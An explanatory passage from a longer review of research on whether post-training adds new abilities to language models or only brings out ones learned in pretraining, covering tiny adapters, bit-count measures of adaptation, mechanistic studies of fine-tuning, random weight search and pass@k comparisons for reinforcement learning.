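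Over a whole model the numbers still add up. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, count 81 million trained parameters for Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at rank 32. At rank 1 that would be about 2.5 million. A variant called LoRA-XS goes lower with the help of the singular value decomposition, W ≈ UΣVᵀ, which finds the r input directions that a matrix amplifies most (V), the strength of each (Σ), and the output directions they lead to (U). LoRA-XS freezes all three and trains only a small r-by-r matrix R between them:

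W′ = W + U · Σ · R · Vᵀ

This takes r² numbers per matrix, but a large model has hundreds of matrices, so even at rank 1 the total runs to hundreds. To reduce it further, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, built R from fixed random matrices P₁, P₂ and so on:

R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ

The trainable numbers are v₁ to vᵤ, and all the matrices in the network can share them. The adapter, called TinyLoRA, can therefore have as few as one parameter.

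Morris and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% by training 13 such numbers, which fit in 26 bytes, with reinforcement learning on GSM8K. With 120 numbers, accuracy reached 95%. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions gave only 83% and 84% with adapters of the same sizes. The researchers explain the difference by the amount of information in the training signal. To imitate a written solution, a model has to learn its wording as well as its method, and a very small adapter cannot store both. In reinforcement learning, the model learns only whether each attempt got the right answer, which is at most one bit. Four attempts at each of 7,500 problems, over three passes through the set, provide at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes.

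However, the model's developers had already fine-tuned it extensively, as "Instruct" in its name indicates. Its initial score is also uncertain. Another comparison in the same paper uses a baseline from a different team's evaluation, in which the model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before the additional training. Training 13 parameters on harder problems raises this to 91.8%. Harder tests provide better evidence. Across six sets of mathematics problems, the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 55.2% with full fine-tuning, so the 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the full gain.

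Kulkarni and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten models, including base models that had not been through post-training. Training at most four parameters with reinforcement learning improved the base versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and DeepSeek by no more than 1.9 points. But Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, rose by 6.9 points with four parameters, 16.9 with 256, and 28.5 with an ordinary LoRA of 81 million parameters. The Instruct version gained only 2.9 points even with that LoRA, much less than in the earlier paper, although the two teams used different prompts and limits on answer length.

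The most striking results from tiny adapters thus apply largely to Qwen. Morris and colleagues had also found that Llama models needed about ten times as many adapter parameters as Qwen models, and they mention the suspicion that Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. Their own tentative explanation is that the model already contains the knowledge needed to solve the problems and only its style has to change, for instance towards longer solutions. They tested the adapters only on mathematics.

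### Measuring adaptation in bits

A thousand examples, 13 parameters and a page of prompt are hard to compare because they come in different units. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compare them by the length, in bits, of a computer program that contains the examples, the parameters or the prompt, loads the pretrained model, and answers questions. That length limits how much information the adaptation can have added.

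Their formal account starts with a task T, which consists of possible inputs, a probability for each input, and a rule that scores answers. The score of a program P is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target:

C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

This adapts an idea from the 1960s, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. The new definition covers any number of inputs and allows imperfect answers. For school mathematics at 90% accuracy the value is presumably enormous, since the program would have to understand English, plan a solution and calculate. Now suppose the program may also read the weights θ of a pretrained model, and that these do not count towards its length:

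C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

The difference, C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ), is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex without a pretrained model but simple with one.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program in general, but any working program gives an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore wrote three kinds of program and measured them:

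| What the program contains | How it uses this | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt, with or without examples | Puts it before every question | Compressed text |
| Training examples | Fine-tunes the model on them, then answers | Compressed text |
| A LoRA adapter | Adds it to the model, then answers | 16 bits per parameter, or fewer if training also chooses a lower precision |

The program compresses the text with the language model itself, using arithmetic coding. A token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of 0.25 takes 2 bits and one with a probability of 0.9 takes about 0.15. Text that the model predicts well therefore adds little to the program's size. That size also includes the Python script, which takes between 2,080 and 8,376 bits depending on the method, but not the standard software libraries.

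The tests used SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, and both sizes of Olmo 3, all taken from the end of the first pretraining stage, before mid-training. Without adaptation, they solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 to 72.2%. In translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-weight version from 22.63 to 34.43 on the BLEU scale, which measures overlap with a human translation. All three models needed slightly over 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) to reach their best scores at following precise formatting rules.

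Prompts worked best for the shortest programs, training examples for medium-length ones, and adapters for the longest. If the 4,358-bit program is a prompt, 3,704 of its bits are script and the compressed text takes only about 80 bytes. TinyLoRA's 13 parameters take up 208 bits, far less than the script needed to use them.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models at different points of training. The best programs they found for the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 solved 1.1% of GSM8K with random weights and 67.6% with pretrained weights. The same fine-tuning data and methods were available in both cases, so this is strong evidence that those data could not have taught school mathematics without pretraining.

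Reaching 67.6% took a program of about 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes. The corresponding program for formatting rules was about 3 megabytes, and the one for SmolLM3 on GSM8K was 6.2 gigabytes. But after post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, brought almost no further improvement. The best scores also rose, with SmolLM3's going from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes high performance possible and that post-training lets very short programs achieve it.

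### How firm are the bit counts?

Every figure is an upper limit, so the low ones are more informative than the high ones. The 4,358-bit program exists, so the true complexity at that score cannot be greater. The 6.2 gigabytes for SmolLM3 may be far more than the task requires. That is the size of a complete set of the model's weights, so the program apparently just contains the fine-tuned model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the compressed training data for GSM8K at about 30 million bits, or less than 4 megabytes. A program that contained those data and repeated the same fine-tuning would produce practically the same weights at less than a thousandth of the length. The reduction from gigabytes to a kilobyte therefore partly reflects the methods they tried.

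Post-training also included GSM8K's training problems for both model families, and practice with the formatting rules. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the reduction, and they ran the comparison on translation and a test of sentence logic as well. The post-trained models had also been through mid-training, which raised the smaller Olmo 3's mathematics score by 36 points in its developers' own tests. The comparison cannot separate the effects of mid-training and post-training.

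Complexity also depends on the choice of programming language. Changing the language provably alters every complexity by at most a constant, however hard the task. But that constant could be thousands of bits, which is negligible for a program of many megabytes and large for one of 4,358 bits. It could account for small differences between short programs, but it is far too small to explain the gap between kilobytes and the terabytes of pretraining text.

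### Does performance level off early?

Raghavendra and colleagues attack the hypothesis itself, which they call "at best, an over-simplification". If a model already had the ability, they reason, a few examples should bring out all of it. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction-following and questions that require several steps. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

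P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 4, sixteen times as many examples would double the accuracy. Such a law cannot hold indefinitely, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but the scores did not show the early levelling off that the hypothesis would suggest. Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept declining up to the full 7,500. This helps reconcile their results with LIMA's, which showed a plateau in helpfulness grades.

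Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a model can need little information to get a good score on a task but a lot to get an excellent one, which is why their definition includes the target score δ. The larger Olmo 3 reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 150 kilobytes, the size of a photograph, and much longer programs hardly improved on that score.

This reply is reasonable, but its claim is weaker than the original. Zhou and colleagues wrote that models learn their capabilities almost entirely in pretraining. The new version describes a trade-off between program length and score, and its proposers admit they know of no principled way to decide when an adaptation stops being superficial. Steady improvement with more data is compatible with the new version but is still evidence against the original.

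### Small changes and shallow changes

Chen and colleagues took "superficial" to mean close to the output. They froze all the inner layers of Llama 2 and trained only the output layer to imitate the official chat version. This training can change which words the model is likely to produce, but not how it processes the question. It removed all toxic and unsafe answers on their tests. On TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, it raised the smaller model's score from 34% to 66%, close to the chat version's 68%. In mathematics it recovered only part of the gain. The smaller model reached 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for its chat version, and the larger reached 22.6%, compared with 32.4%.

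They conclude that reasoning requires deeper changes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that the output layer is a poor place to look for a short program. When they applied the method to Olmo 3, it produced programs that were longer and less accurate than the best alternatives. The output layer of the smaller Llama 2 has about 131 million weights, ten million times as many as the 13-parameter adapter.

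Chen and colleagues ask where in the network a change has to take place, while Vergara-Browne and colleagues ask how much information the change contains. Their results are compatible because a change that contains very little information can still affect the whole network. TinyLoRA, for example, changes every layer with a few bytes. But the results rule out one popular reading of the hypothesis, that post-training only adjusts the model's choice of words at the end of an otherwise unchanged calculation.

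Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, reached a similar conclusion. He asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Post-training made the answers less accurate on average. For two models whose developers had released a checkpoint after every training stage, he joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another and traced the change mainly to the early layers. The models' internal vectors for the text itself changed little, as the hypothesis would predict, but the models used those vectors differently when processing later parts of the prompt.

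### A short program can still be hard to find

Even if we measured its length perfectly, a short program would show that adaptation added little information, but not that anyone could have used the ability before adaptation.

A short program can be hard to find. Suppose a disk holds an excellent chess program, encrypted with a 128-bit key. Given the disk, a short script containing the key plays excellent chess, so the complexity of the task is very low. But someone without the key may have to try up to 2¹²⁸ possibilities, so the disk is useless to them in practice. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not the data, computation and trial and error that went into finding it.

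The time the program takes to run does not count either. A program that contains only the rules of chess and a learning algorithm can be short, yet it can become far stronger than any human if it plays against itself for long enough. Most people would say that this training created the ability, although almost no information came from outside. The formal hypothesis is meant to exclude such cases by requiring that the task be complex without the pretrained model, but nobody has measured that complexity for school mathematics. Writing a trained model's weights into the program gives an upper limit of many gigabytes, and the failure of the random network shows only that a few methods do not work.

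How hard the short program was to find is therefore separate evidence, and it differs between the cases. The URIAL prompt is strong evidence that the ability was usable, because a person wrote the prompt by hand and a different set of three examples worked equally well. TinyLoRA's 13 numbers are weaker evidence, because finding them took tens of thousands of graded attempts. However, the search can take far fewer attempts. Kulkarni and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with Bayesian optimisation, which tries settings of the adapter, records how many problems each solves, and uses the results to choose the next setting. For adapters of up to four parameters, it overtook the final result of reinforcement learning after about 2,000 attempted solutions on average, compared with about 101,000 for reinforcement learning. The gains were small on most models, but where four numbers and a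 few thousand attempts are enough, the ability must have been easy to bring out.

Li and Liu's distinction between eliciting and creating an ability depends on how much effort it takes to find the program. A short program that someone can find within the stated budget counts as elicitation, while an equally short one that takes enormous effort to find may not. Whether reinforcement learning usually stays within such a budget is a separate dispute, which depends on how often the base model already succeeds.

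A model can also contain information that it doesn't use in its answers. Laubrock gave models true and false statements, some negated, and trained a probe, which is a simple classifier, on the models' internal vectors. The probe separated true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models did not use this information when asked directly. Post-training corrected their answers.

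His last experiment shows that a small training set can do more than bring out a skill the model already has. He added 2,000 news texts, each correctly labelled as written by a person or by AI, to a model's fine-tuning data. The model became better at recognising AI-written newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but it tended to mistake human chat messages for AI-written ones and AI-written ones for human. A probe trained on the base model's vectors for news texts made the same mistake on the chats. The model had learned from the labels to rely on a distinction it already represented, which was the wrong one for chats.

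## What does fine-tuning change inside the network?

A short program can adapt a pretrained model, but we can't infer from its length what happens to the mechanisms the model learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning might erase an old mechanism and build a new one in its place, or it might leave the old mechanism running and change only how the network uses the result. To find out which happens, researchers have compared the mechanisms, output probabilities and internal vectors of base models with those of their tuned versions. They have also tested models whose weights are close to the pretrained ones.

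### A wrapper around an old mechanism

Nobody has a complete list of the mechanisms in a large language model, so in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers whose abilities they had chosen. They built some with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program directly into transformer weights, and trained the others on strings generated at random from a set of grammar rules.

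In the main task, a model learned during pretraining to count certain letters in a string, most often the letter a, and then learned during fine-tuning to count b. Some of the fine-tuning strings contained exactly one more b than a, so a model that could already count a could take a shortcut and add one to that count. Jain and colleagues varied the share of strings with this shortcut from none to all. They also varied how often b had come up in pretraining, from 0.1% to 30% of the counting examples, and fine-tuned at either a tenth or a hundredth of the average pretraining learning rate.

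When b had been rare in pretraining, the tuned models generally counted it correctly only in strings with the shortcut. They were evidently still counting a and adding one. Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper. If f(x) is the result of the old mechanism for input x, the tuned model computes

g(f(x)), here with g(n) = n + 1

When b had been more common, the models learned to count it properly, even if most of the fine-tuning strings had the shortcut.

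Several tests showed that the old mechanism was still there. After fine-tuning at the lower rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a and damaged the ability to count b. A probe could still read the number of a's from the internal vectors. Jain and colleagues also retrained the tuned models on the original task. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, models that had seen b often in pretraining needed only 100 to 1,000 steps to count a well again, and models that had rarely seen it needed about 3,000. A control model that had learned to count b in pretraining, but not a, needed 4,500 steps and the higher learning rate.

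For a more realistic test, they took models trained on TinyStories, the collection of children's stories, and fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. The most effective of three procedures reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a control model whose pretraining data had contained no twists. They then trained both kinds of model on stories with twists. After 30 steps, twists appeared in 44% to 56% of the fine-tuned models' stories, depending on the learning rate used in the earlier fine-tuning, and in 31% of the control's. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% to 81% for the fine-tuned models and 44% for the control. By 3,000 steps, the control had caught up. The fine-tuned models had therefore kept something that made relearning faster, although the control also learned the skill fairly quickly without it.

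In the counting experiments, a wrapper was unusually easy to learn because it only had to add one. Without that shortcut, and at the higher learning rate, fine-tuning did change which letters the compiled model attended to. Whether fine-tuning leaves a mechanism intact therefore depends on the new task and the learning rate. Jain and colleagues limit their claim to fine-tuning with a much lower learning rate than in pretraining, which is the common practice.

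Jain and colleagues cite two studies from about the same time, by Kotha and colleagues and by Prakash and colleagues, which used different experiments and also concluded that fine-tuning is unlikely to alter a model's underlying capabilities. The quick recovery of suppressed skills in Marosi and Antal's chess models supports the same conclusion. It is less clear where in the network the change occurs. Jain and colleagues often found the wrapper in the later half of the network, while Laubrock traced the effect of post-training on two language models mainly to the early layers. "Wrapper" is therefore a good description of how the new computation uses the old one, but the wrapper need not be a thin layer at the end of the network.

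### Tuning as a difference in probabilities

Large models are too complicated to take apart neuron by neuron, but anyone with access to their output probabilities can compare them before and after tuning. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, used this comparison to combine the pretraining of one model with the tuning of another. For every possible next token y, their method computes

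log p(y) = log p_large base(y) + [log p_small tuned(y) − log p_small base(y)] − log Z

The bracket contains the change that tuning made to the small model. The method adds this change to the large base model's log-probability without changing any weights, and the constant Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose someone asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, and only two tokens are possible, "Paris" and "1955". Both are true of his birth, but only "Paris" answers the question. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

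| | "Paris" | "1955" |
|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Small base model | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Small tuned model | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Small tuned ÷ small base | 4 | 0.25 |
| Large base × that ratio | 1.60 | 0.15 |
| After division by the sum, 1.75 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

Adding log-probabilities is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the table multiplies them. Tuning made the small model four times as likely to name the place, and the multiplication carries that preference over to the large model. If a wrong city is included as a third token, and tuning raises the small model's probability for both cities by the same factor, the odds between them stay the same as in the large base model, which is more likely to favor the right one.

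The formula comes from a standard description of reinforcement learning, in which training maximises a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The best model under that rule multiplies each base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a model tuned by any method fits this description if we define the reward as the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities and the base model's. The method is therefore widely applicable, but for the same reason the decomposition doesn't show where knowledge comes from. Any new facts that the small model learned during tuning would also be in the bracket.

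The evidence comes from combining a base model of one size with the difference that fine-tuning makes in a model of another size. Mitchell and colleagues did this with Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon, using small versions with 7 billion weights and large ones with up to 180 billion. The models answered everyday requests and questions about science and history, and GPT-4 graded the answers for factual accuracy and helpfulness. Adding the tuning difference of a small model to a large base model closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large tuned models. The opposite combination, a small base model with the tuning difference of a large one, improved helpfulness more than accuracy.

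The result for facts fits the evidence that models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining. The result for helpfulness is harder to interpret. "Larger-scale tuning" here refers to the size of the tuned model, regardless of the amount of tuning data, and a large model's tuning difference also depends on its pretraining. A model has to recognise what the user wants before tuning can make its replies more useful, and a large pretrained model is better at that. Adding the large model's tuning difference to the small model can therefore transfer some of the large model's pretraining too. In addition, GPT-4 scored helpfulness by estimating whether a critical user would be satisfied, and such graders can favour a pleasant style over a correct answer.

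### A push that is the same for every input

Between the weights and the output are the hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, compared these vectors before and after tuning. If h(x) is the hidden state for an input x at some layer, the change is

h_tuned(x) − h_base(x) = shared part + input-specific part

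The shared part is the average change over all inputs, and the input-specific part is the remainder. Suppose tuning moves one input by (3, 1) and another by (3, −1). The shared part is (3, 0), and the remainders are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Measured by squared length, the shared part makes up 9 of the 10 units in each change, or 90%.

For the comparison, Gröger and colleagues used LoRA, the low-rank method, to adapt 18 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights to each of 26 benchmarks. Seventeen benchmarks were tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the other nine were behaviours, such as answering in French, talking like a pirate, or repeating the last word of the input. On the 17 tests, the shared part made up 83% of the change on average, and individual changes pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.91 to their average (1 means exactly the same direction).

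That similarity is less informative than it looks. An untrained adapter with random weights reached 0.84 on the same measure, probably because the hidden states of different inputs share a large component, which any fixed matrix will move in the same direction for every input. Removing one part of the trained change and measuring what the model can still do is more informative.

Gröger and colleagues therefore replaced the output of each trained adapter with its shared part, so that the adapter added the same vector for every input. The models kept 85% of the gain on the 17 tests and 86% on the nine behaviours. The change also acts mostly before the model starts to answer. In a set of tasks with generated answers, an adapter active only while the model processed the prompt kept 83% of its gain, while one active only while the model generated the answer kept 12%. This is further evidence that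 tuning does more than adjust the choice of words at the end of the calculation.

Removing the shared part still left 61% of the gain on the 17 tests, and two other ways of removing it left 84% and 75%. The percentages for the shared part and the rest add up to far more than 100, so their effects overlap, and either one alone can produce most of the improvement on these tests. The trained adapters depend more on the shared part for behaviours such as answering in French or as a pirate, where removing it left only 33%.

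### One vector per layer

If a constant is enough, it should be possible to train one directly. Gröger and colleagues did this with a "shift adapter", which at each layer adds one trained vector to the hidden states, the same for every input and position. Its accuracy averaged 0.746 over the 18 models and 17 tests, compared with 0.745 for LoRA at rank 8 and 0.620 for the models without adaptation. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the shift adapter had about 43,000 trained numbers and LoRA had 9.2 million. Full fine-tuning reached 0.718, but it ran for only 500 steps on each task, so this is unlikely to be the best it can do.

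Adding the same vector everywhere can help a model give different answers to different questions because later layers are nonlinear. For example, a unit might pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If two inputs give it −1 and 2, it returns 0 and 2. Adding 1.5 to both values makes it return 0.5 and 3.5, so the first result rises by 0.5 and the second by 1.5. Everything that distinguishes one input from another still comes from the frozen network. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the base model already has the expertise, and that adaptation only moves the network into a state where it uses that expertise.

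Their most useful evidence for this conclusion comes from repeating the experiment on saved checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. The adaptation data and procedure stayed the same, and only the amount of earlier training changed. These are the average accuracies on the 17 tests, where always giving the most common answer scores 30%:

| Checkpoint | No adaptation | Shift adapter | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 28% | 30% | 32% |
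| 9 billion | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| 105 billion | 33% | 45% | 45% |
| 449 billion | 47% | 65% | 65% |
| 3,896 billion | 56% | 72% | 72% |
| Released base model | 62% | 74% | 74% |
| Final model after post-training | 63% | 73% | 73% |

The same small amount of tuning helped a fully pretrained model a great deal but did almost nothing for a barely pretrained one. The developers' post-training, by contrast, did not change the accuracy the model could reach with adaptation. Tuning also began to work for different skills at different points in pretraining. By 9 billion tokens, a constant vector could raise accuracy at classifying short texts from 57% to 86%, but even at 105 billion, it could not make the model answer science questions well.

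However, the tests favour this result because all 17 ask the model to choose from a fixed set of answers or labels, so much of the improvement may come from learning which labels to use. The shift adapter raised accuracy from 51% to nearly 99% on DBpedia, where the model sorts articles by topic, but only from 51% to 54% on questions from medical entrance exams. A constant shift might do worse where tuning has to improve a long chain of reasoning, which these tests do not require.

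Examples in a prompt seem to work differently from LoRA. Gröger and colleagues put four solved examples before each question and measured the average change in the hidden states. This average change was almost perpendicular to LoRA's shared part, and on its own it kept only 46% of the gain on simple transformations such as copying, compared with 89% for LoRA. A prompt and an adapter can produce similar behaviour through different changes inside the network.

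### Rules the base model could not know

Two of the nine behaviours followed arbitrary rules that no pretraining text could have contained. One was a cipher that replaced the first letter of the input, and the other was a table that assigned an unrelated word to each letter of the alphabet. With only its shared part, the LoRA adapter kept 84% of its gain on the cipher but 64% on the table, so some of what it had learned about the table was in its input-specific part.

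A shift adapter trained directly on such tables could still memorise about 200 entries. This weakens the argument from constant vectors, because they can store new information as well as bring out old abilities. Gröger and colleagues distinguish new information from old abilities by testing inputs that were not in the training data. After training on 8 of the table's 26 letters, the shift adapter correctly answered 28% of prompts with those letters and 0.1% of prompts with the others. For behaviours such as answering in French, 8 training examples produced 59% of the full gain on new questions. Eight examples cannot teach a model French, so that ability must have come from pretraining.

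Another experiment compared what constant vectors and LoRA can learn. The models had to apply a rule to a list of made-up words and choose one of three answers, so guessing gives 33%. Before any tuning, Gröger and colleagues trained a probe to predict the correct answer from the base model's hidden states. For rules based on the number of words or the first letter, the probe was right 77% to 100% of the time, and a shift adapter learned the rule too. When the answer depended on the number of vowels, the probe and the shift adapter both scored close to chance. LoRA at its larger size did somewhat better, with 55% on one model and 52% on another, so it had partly learned something that the probe did not detect in the base model. Constant vectors may therefore explain most of what tuning does on familiar tasks, but tuning can do more than constant vectors can.

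### Better models among random neighbours

All these comparisons start from a tuned model that gradient descent has found. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, searched the surroundings of the pretrained weights without gradient descent, by adding random noise to every weight and testing the result. They define the solution density as the probability that such a change improves the score by at least a chosen margin m:

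δ(m) = Pr[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

Here θ is the pretrained weights, s is the score on a task, and ε is the noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001 for each weight. If a model scores 60% on the task and 80 of 1,000 noisy copies score at least 65%, the density at a margin of 5 points is 8%.

For a network with random weights, the density is practically zero, and guessing is hopeless. Around large pretrained models it is high enough for a crude method of adaptation, which Gan and Isola call RandOpt:

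1. Make 5,000 copies of the model, each with different random noise.
2. Score every copy on 200 training problems and keep the best 50.
3. Give each new question to all 50 and take the most common answer.

The density rose with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of noisy copies that did at least as well as the original on GSM8K rose from 0% at 0.5 billion weights to 64% at 32 billion. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. Part of the increase may only reflect larger models' greater tolerance for noise, since these shares include copies that merely matched the original. But the share that improved by 5% or more also grew with size. The improved copies were mostly specialists, and noise that helped with one task tended to hurt others.

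RandOpt needed a pretrained model. On Countdown, it scored near zero at every model size when it started from random weights. Even with pretraining, it did not help a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights, and large gains began at around 1.5 billion. Gan and Isola reproduced the pattern in a small network that continues curves. Without pretraining, none of 1,000 noisy copies could continue a straight line. After pretraining on a mixture of lines, waves and other shapes, the copies continued the curve in many different ways, and some fitted the line well. After pretraining on lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect and noise could not improve it. Variety in the pretraining data seems to matter in this small example, but nobody has shown that it produces the effect in language models.

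### How much of the gain is reasoning?

A noisy copy that scores higher counts as better, even if it only puts its answer in the right place more often. Gan and Isola measured this effect for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on GSM8K, where RandOpt reached 86.7%. About three fifths of the improvement, 19.0 points, came from questions that the original model had solved but presented in a format the strict checker rejected. The other 12.3 points came from questions it had answered wrongly.

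These figures imply that the original model scored about 56% under the strict checker, but the paper's main comparison gives its score as 79.8%. RandOpt's 87.1% is only about 7 points higher than that. Some of this smaller gain also comes from voting, since the unchanged model scored 82.5% when it answered each question repeatedly and the most common answer counted.

The 50 votes also make it harder to compare RandOpt with ordinary training. Gan and Isola report that RandOpt mostly matches or beats standard reinforcement-learning methods for the same amount of training computation, but in the main comparison those methods gave only one answer to each question. When they also used voting on Countdown, their scores rose substantially. The best single noisy copy was clearly better than the original model but much worse than the group of 50. To avoid running 50 models, Gan and Isola fine-tuned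 the original 3-billion-weight model on the group's answers. The resulting model scored 84.3% on GSM8K, so part of the gain remains without voting, though this last step uses gradient descent again.

RandOpt was also much weaker on some tasks. On a set of short programming problems, it raised the score of the base version of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 from 29.1% to 40.5%, while GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, reached 58.5%. The main comparison only covered models with up to 8 billion weights, and gains on Countdown levelled off as models and the number of guesses grew. Gan and Isola leave open how far such a search can go beyond what the base model can do.

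Gröger and colleagues repeated the search on their own 18 models with 300 noisy copies at each of several noise levels, looking for copies that gained at least 10 points on fresh questions. On GSM8K, they found such copies for 12 of the models. For the nine behaviours, they found them in only 12 of 162 combinations of model and behaviour, and never for answering in French or as a pirate. A constant vector reliably produced both, so an ability can be present in a model and still be very hard to find by chance.

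They attribute the difference to how precise the push has to be. For each behaviour, they rotated and rescaled the trained vectors and measured how much they could change them before losing half the gain. Random search succeeded in 17% of the most tolerant quarter of cases and in none of the least tolerant quarter. A high solution density therefore shows that many small changes bring out an ability, but a low density does not show that the ability is missing. Gan and Isola suggest that high density may also partly explain why reinforcement learning with random rewards sometimes improves a model.

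## Does reinforcement learning add ability or make existing ability reliable?

Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own attempts instead of giving it answers to imitate, so the model could in principle find solutions that nobody showed it. Programs trained this way discovered new strategies in Go and in video games, and after reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 appeared, many researchers expected language models to do the same. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether language models find new solutions this way.

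### Learning from graded attempts

GRPO, the most common algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often eight.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average r̄ and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation s. The result is the answer's advantage, A = (r − r̄)/s.
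4. Gradient descent makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable.

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every advantage is 0 and the problem contributes nothing to the update. GRPO therefore learns only from problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

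Problems the model rarely solves often fail to meet that condition. If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, all eight attempts fail with probability (1 − p)⁸. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) gives this probability as 43% for a problem the model solves one time in ten, 66% for one time in twenty, and 92% for one time in a hundred.

### Counting problems solved in k attempts

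Researchers compare a model's pass@k before and after training to find out whether training adds solutions or only makes existing ones more frequent. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a single problem it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that one attempt is correct, and a benchmark score is the average over problems.

Since p is unknown, researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and estimate

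pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only wrong answers. With four answers, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs include the correct one, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. Putting the observed success rate of 25% into the first formula would give 0.44. Estimates made this way are too low on average.

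A model can improve on single attempts and get worse on many. Suppose that before training it solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%, and that after training it solves A on 90% and B never. These are the averages over the two problems:

| Attempts (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 41.9% | 50.0% |
| 7 | 52.5% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 86.3% | 50.0% |
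| 256 | 99.7% | 50.0% |

The trained model is almost three times as likely to succeed on one attempt, but the untrained model overtakes it when each gets seven attempts. Researchers call this a crossover. It occurs here because training made one solution reliable but caused the model to lose the other.

### The case that training only sharpens

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that base models overtook their trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when both had enough attempts at each problem. For mathematics, they compared base versions of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) with copies trained by GRPO, using tests that ranged from the school problems of GSM8K to AIME 2024, a hard American competition. The trained models did better on one attempt, but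 the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. Two other trained models, known for their AIME results, were nearly 30% ahead of their base models on one attempt but fell behind with more.

They then looked for problems that only the trained model could solve and found almost none on AIME 2024. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's answers, although they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that training concentrates probability on correct answers the model could already produce, and that this often narrows the range of problems it can solve.

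The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model with six algorithms, including GRPO and the older PPO, and measured how far each trained model's single-attempt score fell short of the base model's score on 256 attempts. On one test set, the gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six. As training went on, the share of training problems solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts declined. The base model still overtook the trained model given enough attempts when their word choices were made equally random, so more cautious sampling does not fully explain the loss.

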